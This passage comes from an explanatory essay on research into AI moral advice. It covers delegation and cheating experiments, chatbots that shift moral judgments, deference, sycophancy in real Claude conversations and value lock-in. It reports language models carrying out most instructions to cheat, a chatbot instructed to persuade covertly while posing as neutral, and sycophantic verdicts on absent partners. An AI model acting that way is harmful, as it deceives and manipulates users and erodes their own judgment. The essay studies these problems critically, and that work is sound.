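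In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report them, instructing it in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were nearly the same.

| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| The person reported the rolls | About 95% |
| The machine, following a rule the person wrote for each number | About 75% |
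| The machine, trained on one of three sets of example reports the person picked | About 50% |
| The machine, pursuing a goal the person set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily people could avoid admitting to themselves that they were cheating. Writing the rule "if the die shows one, report six" means spelling out a lie, whereas people who turn a dial toward profit can let the machine misreport the roll and tell themselves they never asked for that.

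Part of the drop may come from how the researchers classified people. The dial had seven settings, and only the setting at the accuracy end counted as honest, so anyone who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. Two of the three example sets were dishonest. But the main findings held when the researchers used the reported numbers instead of these categories, and the vaguer methods increased full cheating as well as partial cheating. The machines in these studies were simple programs rather than chatbots.

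When people instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. They asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people. According to the 2025 working paper by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a second task, where cheating meant under-reporting income to avoid a tax that went to the Red Cross.

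Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often. Warnings reduced cheating, and an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of each person's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness. But developers can hardly write a separate ban for every way of cheating. A human assistant who refuses to lie for her employer also gives him a chance to think again, which he loses if he switches to a machine that obeys.

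### Why better reasons may not lead to better conduct

In the die-roll studies, nearly everyone who reported their own rolls told the truth. Since the researchers assigned people at random, those who delegated to a machine were presumably just as honest to begin with, but delegating made cheating easier to overlook. Most of them didn't need an assistant to teach them better arguments for honesty. Making them write out an explicit rule would probably have done more good.

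Better reasoning also does little for people who already know what they should do but don't do it, like the person in Giubilini and Savulescu's example who opposes violence yet lashes out. The woman may be able to explain why she owes her father an apology and still not call him.

Getting better at giving reasons can even make things worse, because a person may also get better at finding excuses. The woman could tell her sister that the outburst was justified because the cattle had suffered, though perhaps not in front of the children. She would get full marks on the measure that Jin and colleagues used, because she would have given both a reason and a qualification.

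The timing of help also matters, because the warmth people felt toward the other party had mostly faded within a week, and an opportunity to act on it might not come for a month. An assistant that was present when the opportunity came might have more effect than one that offered excellent arguments weeks earlier.

But these results do not show that reasoning is useless. A ten-minute conversation is a weak intervention, and a single choice is a crude measure of how someone behaves. Better reasoning can also leave a decision unchanged, as it may have done for the Alabama students who still supported executions after their course. And what people say has some relation to what they do. In the immigration experiment, people who said they were more willing to act were also more likely to sign up for emails, though the correlation was modest (0.28).

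### The trial that is missing

None of these experiments combines months of use, a record of how people behave in their own lives, and a standard of improvement set in advance. Such a trial would be expensive but would not require new technology.

Researchers could randomly assign people to use a Socratic assistant, an assistant that gives verdicts, or an ordinary chatbot for a year. A fourth group could write about their moral problems for the same amount of time without AI, because regular reflection might help by itself. In the last month, everyone would go without AI, as in the test for moral deskilling.

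Before the trial, the researchers would have to publish what they would count as better conduct. This could include conduct that people with very different moral views approve of, such as keeping promises and not cheating. The die-roll task would be an inexpensive test of honesty, and earlier research has linked cheating on it to behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares on public transport. Each participant could also write down at the start what she wanted to do better. The woman might list visiting her father every month and giving up factory-farmed meat.

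Participants' own reports would not be enough, because an assistant might teach people to describe themselves more flatteringly. Friends and relatives who didn't know which group a participant was in could report whether she had kept her promises. For conflicts, a panel could hear both sides and decide what each person owed the other, and the researchers could later ask the other person whether the participant had done what she owed. That would avoid the main weakness of the live chats about real conflicts, where an unnecessary apology counted as progress.

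The trial would need about 1,000 people in each group still taking part at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 61 and 67 per cent. It would have to recruit many more, since Lira Luttges and colleagues lost 16 per cent of their participants in a single week.

Even this trial would be hard to interpret if people changed their minds about what counts as better. After a year, the woman might say that she no longer cares about factory farming and has been right to eat what she likes. She would have failed by the list she wrote at the start but improved by her new values. She might have thought the question through, or the assistant might have swayed her, much as the chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) pushed people toward stricter or more lenient judgments when instructed to. The researchers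 should report both results and keep the conversations so that others can examine how her view changed.

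## Can an assistant shift people toward its own values?

If someone's moral views change during a year of talking to an assistant, asking them why won't reveal how much the assistant contributed. Researchers can learn more by randomly assigning people to assistants with different moral outlooks. If people whose assistant stresses duties end up caring more about duties than people whose assistant stresses consequences, the assistants caused the difference. To count as a value shift, the change should also last and affect cases the assistant never discussed.

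In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two such chatbots from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. One argued from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones.

### Measuring two inclinations separately

Psychologists often study moral inclinations with dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. How often someone approves of the harm is ambiguous on its own, because a person who refuses may strongly oppose harming anyone or may not care much how many people survive.

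Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, a method that the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013. It compares answers to two kinds of dilemma. Suppose a guard refuses to unlock a burning building, and the only way to get his key is to break his arm. If five people are inside, the dilemma is incongruent, because utilitarian and deontological considerations favour different answers. If only luggage is inside, it is congruent, because both favour leaving the guard alone.

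The method assumes that, with probability U, the consequences decide a person's answer. She then refuses to break the guard's arm for the luggage but agrees to do it for the five people. If the consequences don't decide her answer, then with probability D her aversion to the harm does, and she refuses in both cases. Otherwise she agrees in both. Her chances of rejecting the harm are therefore:

P(reject | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

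P(reject | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Researchers observe the two rejection rates and solve for U and D:

U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Someone who rejects 90 per cent of the harms in congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent in incongruent ones has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. Someone who rejects 60 per cent in congruent dilemmas and 50 per cent in incongruent ones has U = 0.1 and D ≈ 0.56. A test with only incongruent dilemmas would give both people the same score, although both inclinations are weaker in the second person.

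The method cannot calculate D for anyone who follows the consequences every time, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out one such person in their first study and four in their second.

D is also harder to interpret than its name suggests. It rises if someone answers "no" more often in both kinds of dilemma, so a higher D could reflect either respect for a moral rule or a general reluctance to approve of drastic action. Gawronski later helped develop a model that separates the two.

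### Twenty dilemmas, and two weeks later

The first study analysed data from 124 people who took part in three sessions. They first judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, averaging two or three exchanges on each, and judged each one again after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The table shows average scores on a standardised scale.

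| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no clear effect on the other inclination. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. The first difference means that about 82 per cent of the people who talked to the deontological chatbot were more deontological than the average person in the other group. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still substantial.

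The deontological shift faded significantly over those two weeks, but the utilitarian shift did not. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian influence may last longer, but the evidence is weak because the scores fell by similar amounts, 0.23 and 0.16.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference between the groups is good evidence that the chatbots' principles mattered. But this study had no control group, so it could not measure how far each chatbot moved people from the answers they would otherwise have given. Answers can also change when people think about the same cases again. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three sessions. If those who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the results would exaggerate its influence.

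A more serious problem is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments rather than just going along with the chatbot. But someone who has argued about whether to break the guard's arm may remember what she decided. A chatbot could also change her answer without changing her values, for example by convincing her that breaking his arm would save the people inside. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reject a harm because they doubt it would work.

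The second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the utilitarian chatbot were more utilitarian by 0.67 standard deviations and about equally deontological. Those who had talked to the deontological chatbot were more deontological by 0.77 standard deviations and less utilitarian by 0.75. So the chatbots moved people away from the judgments they would have made alone, at least immediately. The study had no follow-up and did not test a chatbot that presented both sides.

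### From dilemmas to laws

The second study also tested whether the influence spread to subjects the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants read 11 policy proposals on issues including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. They rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with each proposal and how likely they would be to vote for it.

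Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each chatbot's effect on people's moral inclinations changed their support for the policies. The deontological chatbot strengthened deontological inclinations, which lowered willingness to vote for all 11 policies and agreement with ten of them. Agreement with these ten fell by an estimated 0.22 to 0.52 points, with the largest drop for abortion rights. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on support for any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, because people who care equally about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences will be.

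If the result is right, a voter who supports the death penalty could become less willing to vote for it after a conversation about burning buildings. But the effects on policy support are indirect. They combine an estimate of how much the chatbot raised deontological inclinations with an estimate of how much less people with stronger deontological inclinations supported a policy. Random assignment supports only the first estimate. The second is a correlation, and people who say no to many dilemmas might say no to many policies for some other reason. An indirect effect can also appear when overall support barely differs between the groups, because the chatbot may have affected support in other ways too.

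The range of policies also raises doubts about what changed. A rule against harming people would explain opposition to torture, but it is less clear why it would turn someone against both abortion rights and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues propose that people with stronger deontological inclinations worry more about doing wrong by acting, so they prefer to leave existing policies alone. All 11 proposals described a change, so opposing one always meant keeping things as they were. Researchers could test this explanation by asking some participants whether to repeal a policy instead, much as Lee and colleagues reversed the question about the injured deer.

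### A chatbot that pushed in either direction

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could make the same person stricter about one act and more lenient about another. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

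For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for either one if it was exactly 5. For the other four acts, the participant chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, average ratings of acts the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 of the 47 had rated any of the relevant acts low enough to test whether the chatbot could make them stricter. These 26 people's average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control acts hardly changed.

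The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position" and never to reveal which way it was pushing. They told it to use questions and comparisons, and to bring up either the harm an act might do or the pressures on the person who did it. A user could easily have mistaken it for the Socratic assistant that Lara and Deckers proposed. A chatbot can therefore steer people even while it asks questions and avoids giving verdicts.

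Because the first rating determined which way the chatbot tried to persuade someone, regression to the mean could explain some of the change. Someone who rates an act 8 may have been unusually severe at that moment and would probably give a lower rating next time even without a chatbot. To check this, Teng and colleagues compared the acts the chatbot discussed with control acts that had received similar first ratings. Right after the conversations, only ratings of the discussed acts had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect.

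The check gives weaker support for the follow-up results. Over the next two weeks, ratings of the control acts that people had first judged harshly also fell, while ratings of the discussed acts stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take the stable ratings as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed, which casts doubt on their further claim that the effect grew stronger. Choosing the direction at random for each act would have avoided the problem.

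The phrase "human moral values" also overstates what changed. The researchers chose acts that people in a pilot study had judged moderately wrong, with only middling confidence, so that judgments could move either way. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. Someone who had really become more lenient about favouritism would probably also want a milder punishment for the manager.

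Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing, and no more or less likeable, than the one that talked about pets. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the influence. That may be true, but a person can notice that a chatbot is pushing her and still find it likeable. Nobody asked participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

### Do people follow the reasons or the recommendation?

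Lyu and colleagues suggest that chatbots may persuade people by arguing consistently and seeming to have no agenda. A change of view could be an improvement if people are weighing those arguments. But just accepting what the chatbot recommends is moral deference, which many philosophers distrust.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out which it is. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and concern for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it could sell for $300 online.

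In their first study, 189 people in Britain read four sentences of advice on each of six such conflicts. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from Frederick Shields, a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade because they seem to have no agenda, since the advice was about as persuasive when people thought a human had written it.

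Whether the chatbot had given good advice before made no detectable difference to its influence either. In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. Half got useful answers and half got nonsense. One participant, who asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, was told that daily interpretive dance and potted plants would help. People rated the nonsense chatbot far lower, but when it then gave competent advice on a dilemma they had already judged, it changed their answers about as much as the useful one did.

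The third study varied the reasons a chatbot gave when it advised 663 people to make the selfish choice. Some people got sensible reasons, some got absurd ones, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated if it sold for only $200, and some got no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma to make the advice equally long. Sensible reasons were no more persuasive than none. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points toward the selfish choice, while advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points away from it.

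Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer if they see nothing obviously wrong with it. This fits the experiment in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, where advice also influenced moral judgments when it came without an argument.

The laptop study may understate how much reasons influence people, though. Anyone can see why $300 is better than $200, so people may have learned little from sensible reasons for the selfish choice. No group answered the question twice without advice, so some people who read only a recommendation and a restatement may have changed their minds because they thought about the dilemma again.

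Explanations may matter more when advice is surprising. In the conformity experiment modelled on Asch's studies, an AI that explained its choices swayed people even toward verdicts that contradicted accepted moral norms. A recommendation to do something plainly wrong would probably fail the check that Landes and colleagues describe if it came without an explanation, but a fluent explanation might help it pass. If so, explanations would add the most influence to bad advice. This possibility is troubling, and nobody has tested it directly.

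Whether people accept reasons or just recommendations also affects how to interpret Lyu and colleagues' results. People who had only adopted the chatbot's verdicts should give the same answers to the same 20 dilemmas two weeks later, but their answers to unfamiliar dilemmas should be unaffected, whereas people who had accepted its principles should apply them to new cases too. The policy results are slight evidence of this wider influence, but a follow-up with new dilemmas would test it much better.

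### Moving toward advisers they distrust

Distrust might protect people from an assistant's influence, and people often say they distrust AI advice. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, showed 1,008 people in Britain advice on dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group in hiding. People trusted the advice less when it came from an AI than when the same advice came from a human expert. They also said they would blame someone more for following the AI than for following the human. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were less inclined to expect to agree with the adviser next time if it was an AI.

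Participants also distrusted advisers of both kinds who recommended killing one person as a means of saving others. They were more accepting when the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas into a room with fewer people. But once the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less in both situations.

Distrust does not seem to stop people from following an AI's advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI, especially when the advice was utilitarian. They still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological. In the British study of everyday conflicts, people also rated Frederick Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both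 equally.

The mismatch may arise partly because someone can doubt that a chatbot understands morality and still think it is right about the uncle's laptop. Changing an answer in an experiment also has no real consequences, and the same people might be more careful if they had to live with the result.

People's accounts of their own reasoning are not much more informative than their trust ratings. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants who received AI advice described following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own, such as that fewer people would die. They may have reached those conclusions independently or found the reasons after hearing the advice. In the third laptop study, most participants said the AI had not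 affected their answers. Those who read sensible reasons were more likely to say they had rethought the question, but their answers had moved no further than those of people who read no reasons.

### Who changes their mind?

Lyu and colleagues did not examine which people were easiest to influence. Older adults may be one such group. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) compared 74 people aged 65 to 83 with 56 students. Participants judged two dilemmas, one about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley and one about pulling a switch to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. After each judgment, they watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against it, read the argument aloud and judged the case again.

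| Dilemma | Students who reversed their judgment | Older adults who reversed their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Overall, about a third of participants reversed their judgment in each dilemma. The difference between the age groups in the table is suggestive but not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but older adults moved significantly further than students in the switch dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their judgment scored lower on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who did not.

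Age may not be the cause. Only 12 per cent of the older adults had ever used a chatbot, compared with 84 per cent of the students, so the older group may have been responding partly to the novelty. Being persuaded also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since these dilemmas have no agreed answer.

Neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who would reverse their judgment. In both dilemmas, people who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. In the switch dilemma, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to do so. An assistant therefore has the most influence on the questions people are most likely to ask it about, such as the surgeon's close calls.

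A third is a high rate of reversal. People changed their answers much less often in the repeated kidney surveys, where nobody argued against them. But the comparison is rough, and Tamura and colleagues had no group that received counterarguments from a person and no group that just answered again. The experimenter also reminded each participant of their earlier judgment before showing the argument against it, which may have put some pressure on them to reconsider.

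Other evidence suggests that a human adviser would have done about as well. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found across four studies that moral advice from AI and from people was about equally persuasive. In the last study, people made a decision and then received advice. They were much less likely to stick to their decision if the advice opposed it, and those who found the advice helpful were more likely to change their decision. Helpfulness might explain the change, but people may also call advice helpful because they have decided to follow it.

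These comparisons also cast doubt on Teng and colleagues' claim that AI influence may last longer than human influence. They cite earlier research in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within about three days. But their own experiment had no human persuader, and briefly seeing what others think is very different from discussing a case for five minutes.

### Influence without an argument

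An assistant can affect people's moral views without discussing morality. For example, a biased writing assistant can suggest words that favour one side of an issue as someone writes. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, found that such suggestions could change people's attitudes. According to Teng and colleagues, this happened even when the researchers had warned people about the bias.

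Warning people that an assistant is biased may do little, because they still won't know how much of their new opinion to discount. If a voter accepts half a dozen suggestions while writing a letter about the death penalty, the resulting argument feels like her own. Even if she knows the software was biased, she doesn't know what she would have written without it. Someone who simply follows a recommendation can at least remember that it came from somewhere else.

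### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

In the experiments by Lyu, Teng and Landes, researchers decided which side the chatbot would take. The results show that someone who controls an assistant can use it to shift people's moral judgments, even when the chatbot doesn't disclose what it is doing. They don't show how much an ordinary chatbot shifts its users toward its own values, because an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to argue for one moral theory in 20 dilemmas in a row.

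Ordinary chatbots have moral leanings. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested favoured inaction more than people did, and developers such as Anthropic train their models on written principles. But these leanings are usually weaker than the ones Lyu and colleagues built in. Sycophancy also makes a shift toward the chatbot's values less likely, because a chatbot that agrees with its users tends to reinforce the values they already have. It may therefore flatter users with firm opinions but express its own leanings to those who are undecided.

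Researchers could test this without instructing a chatbot to persuade anyone. Lee and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they answer "no" to both versions of a dilemma. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two current models that differ in this way, let them ask about their own problems for a few months, and then give them unfamiliar dilemmas to judge alone. If assistants pass on their values in ordinary use, people who used the model with the stronger bias toward inaction should become more reluctant to act than those who used the other model.

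## What happens when millions of people ask assistants moral questions?

Until someone runs that experiment, records of real conversations are the main evidence about ordinary use. They show what people ask an assistant and how it answers, but rarely what people believed beforehand or did afterwards.

### Handing over a moral judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it could draft a public comment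 for her that doesn't express her view.

| Category | What could go wrong | A severe case | Conversations with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The AI's values override the user's when she leaves moral judgments to it | The user says she trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
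| Action distortion potential | The user acts against her values because she leaves decisions to the AI | The user lets the AI decide in many areas of her life | 0.018% |

The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values are. They compare the user to a patient who depends on her doctor for drugs and for an understanding of her own illness. That dependence gives the doctor power over her, but whether it harms her depends on how the doctor uses it.

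For value judgments, a conversation counted as mild if the user occasionally asked for the AI's opinion, moderate if she regularly relied on it to say what was right or wrong, and severe if she systematically left moral judgments to it. Severe cases in each category made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common, at 0.076 per cent. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean between 10,000 and 76,000 severe cases in each category every day.

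Less severe cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal life. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. The 8 per cent includes false beliefs and scripted messages, so the share in which people handed over a moral judgment is probably lower. The figure is also rough. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier could still have often mistaken mild cases for moderate ones.

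In a typical case of value judgment distortion potential, a user describes a conflict with her partner and asks "am I wrong" or "is this manipulation". Claude calls the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and says the user deserves better, without asking what she thinks love or commitment requires. She accepts the verdict and returns with the next incident, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. The most common verdicts were judgments of character, usually of people in the user's own life. Nearly all these users asked for a verdict, and few disputed it.

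Accepting a verdict isn't always a mistake. A woman whose husband beats her may need someone to tell her plainly that this is abuse. The category covers handing over a judgment to an AI, even when the AI's answer is right. It also reflects Sharma and colleagues' standard that each person must discover her own values. An assistant that used its authority to talk Klincewicz's John out of his racism might be disempowering him by that standard, though it would have improved his judgment by most of the other standards philosophers have proposed.

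A more serious problem with verdicts on a partner is that the assistant has heard only one side. In its 2026 study of personal guidance, Anthropic found sycophancy in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships, compared with 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall. Claude often agreed that the absent person was in the wrong. It was twice as likely to be sycophantic when the user pushed back (18 per cent against 9). So in some of the verdicts that Sharma and colleagues counted, Claude may have been repeating the user's own suspicions with more confidence. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor in relationship guidance.

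### Approval, and the harm that transcripts miss

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In all three categories, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. This fits the experiments in which people preferred sycophantic advice, and gives developers a reason to be careful about training models on such ratings.

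The ratings don't prove that users liked the distortion. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so someone might have given a thumbs up because Claude was kind or wrote a good letter. Most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may not be typical users. This also complicates the finding that conversations with potential for distortion became more common in the rated data over the year. The rise was gradual but sharpest around June 2025, shortly after the release of new Claude models. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started giving ratings.

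In the December sample, the researchers found no case in which a conversation had distorted someone's value judgments. Their method could detect distortion only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for example by saying she regretted listening to the AI. A woman who left her boyfriend on Claude's advice and regretted it a month later would probably not return to that conversation to say so, and someone whose values had changed might never feel regret.

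People notice bad actions more easily. Some users sent a message that Claude wrote for them, then came back and said "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues report that rated conversations with signs of distorted value judgments got fewer thumbs up than average. The signs often included regret, which would explain the low ratings. Users therefore seem to dislike this kind of influence when they notice it, but we can't tell from the ratings how often they fail to notice.

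### Who asks for moral advice

Other companies' figures are less informative about moral questions because they include such questions in broad categories. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*, OpenAI's 2025 study found that 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were about relationships, feelings or personal reflections. That is lower than Anthropic's 6 per cent for personal guidance, but Anthropic also counted people asking what to do about their health, career or money.

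Personal use of ChatGPT is growing. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work-related messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers use up to September 2026. But OpenAI counts requests for advice and requests for information in the same category, "asking", which includes both questions about whether to leave a husband and questions about the capital of Peru.

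Microsoft's *It’s About Time* (2025) found a clear rise in people asking the Copilot assistant for advice, especially on personal matters. The study covered 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot is getting personal* (2025). Religion and philosophy moved up the ranking of topics in the early hours. That doesn't necessarily mean more people ask about them at night, because a topic can also rise when people ask less about the others.

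Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 American adults in 2025 and found that those who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. The correlation was 0.31 in one survey and 0.33 in the other, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked. The link remained when the researchers controlled for age, education, income and politics. This pattern may seem surprising, because the Vatican has warned against treating AI as a substitute for God, and a Catholic website stopped calling its AI a "priest" within two days after complaints.

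Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they ask for moral advice more often in general. The researchers asked about 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and people who consulted these more often also consulted chatbots more often. Religious people were also somewhat more likely to regard chatbots as moral authorities. Believing that moral questions have objective answers did not help explain the difference.

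These people therefore seem to use chatbots alongside other advisers, which gives them some protection against bad advice from any one of them. But the surveys relied on self-reports and can't show that religion causes anyone to consult AI. One concern is that a believer who asks both a priest and a chatbot may find the chatbot more agreeable, since Anthropic's study found that Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality, the highest rate for any topic.

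### Which values the assistant expresses

If assistants influence their users' morality, the effect on society depends partly on whether assistants express the same values in every conversation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) studied this using a sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from February 2025. The study kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer required more than facts, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to label the values that Claude and the user expressed. Most of the conversations were also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures mostly describe an older model.

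Claude supported the user's values in about 43 per cent of these conversations and resisted them in about 5 per cent. When it was supportive and the user had expressed a value, such as authenticity, Claude expressed the same one 20.1 per cent of the time. This mirroring was less common when Claude suggested another way of looking at the matter (15.3 per cent), and rare when it strongly resisted (1.2 per cent), which it usually did because someone wanted help with something harmful. The figures probably understate how often Claude mirrored users' values, because a related value with a different label did not count.

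Claude's values were also more uniform than its users' values. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and professionalism in 22.9 per cent, while authenticity, the most common human value, appeared in only 3.8 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the method, which counted values that Claude implied but counted users' values only when they stated them outright. Being helpful and professional with everyone would also do little to make people's moral views more alike.

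Some of its other values could, such as "healthy boundaries", which was one of the values that set Claude's answers apart in relationship advice. If the woman who shared a birthday dinner with her father asked how often she should visit him, an assistant that stressed boundaries might give different advice from one that stressed a daughter's duty to her parents. It would matter little if one friend stressed boundaries, but an assistant could give the same advice to millions of families, including many in cultures where duty to parents comes first.

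*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) describes this worry as "value homogenization", in which models consistently amplify some values and suppress others. People whose languages and cultures are poorly represented in a model's training would be most at risk.

### Moving in the same direction

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested whether three popular assistants have such an effect. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better job in another city when their partner would rather stay. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had told the assistants to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed list of AI-written considerations instead. After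 each dilemma, everyone answered questions about their own values.

People who had talked to an assistant gave their own interests more weight relative to their ties to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with the control group. This was mainly because they rated personal success and power as more important, while their concern for others fell only slightly. All three assistants had a similar effect, but it had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI.

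The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the list, so the extra time to think may explain some of the shift. Even a brief shift could matter if someone talks to an assistant just before accepting the job.

Participants moved in the same direction but showed no sign of becoming more alike in which values they put first. People can all shift the same way and still differ from each other as much as before. The advice they wrote was not detectably more alike either, although it contained words and ideas from their own conversations. By the third dilemma, those who had used an assistant differed less from each other than the control group did in how strongly they put some values above others, partly because the control group had become more varied. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest convergence.

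A society's average view can therefore shift without any loss of diversity. If supporters and opponents of the death penalty all became slightly more lenient, they would still disagree as much as before.

### When an assistant learns from people it has influenced

Lara and Deckers worried that a moral machine built in the nineteenth century would have enforced that period's views on slavery. A chatbot could entrench current views without forcing anyone to follow them. Developers train new models partly on text and ratings from people who have used earlier ones, so opinions can pass from people to a model and back.

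Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model of this loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. Suppose 100 voters are each estimating how many murders an execution prevents. Each finds some evidence and tells an assistant what she thinks. The assistant combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to all of them. Each voter treats the result as independent evidence, although it includes her own estimate, so she counts that estimate twice and becomes too confident. The assistant then learns her more confident view and passes it on again.

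The outcome depends on how much weight the assistant gives each voter's view, λ₁, and how much weight each voter gives the assistant's, λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence at face value. With N − 1 voters and one assistant, the group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 voters and both weights at 0.2, the result is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong answer. With both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the voters eventually find the truth.

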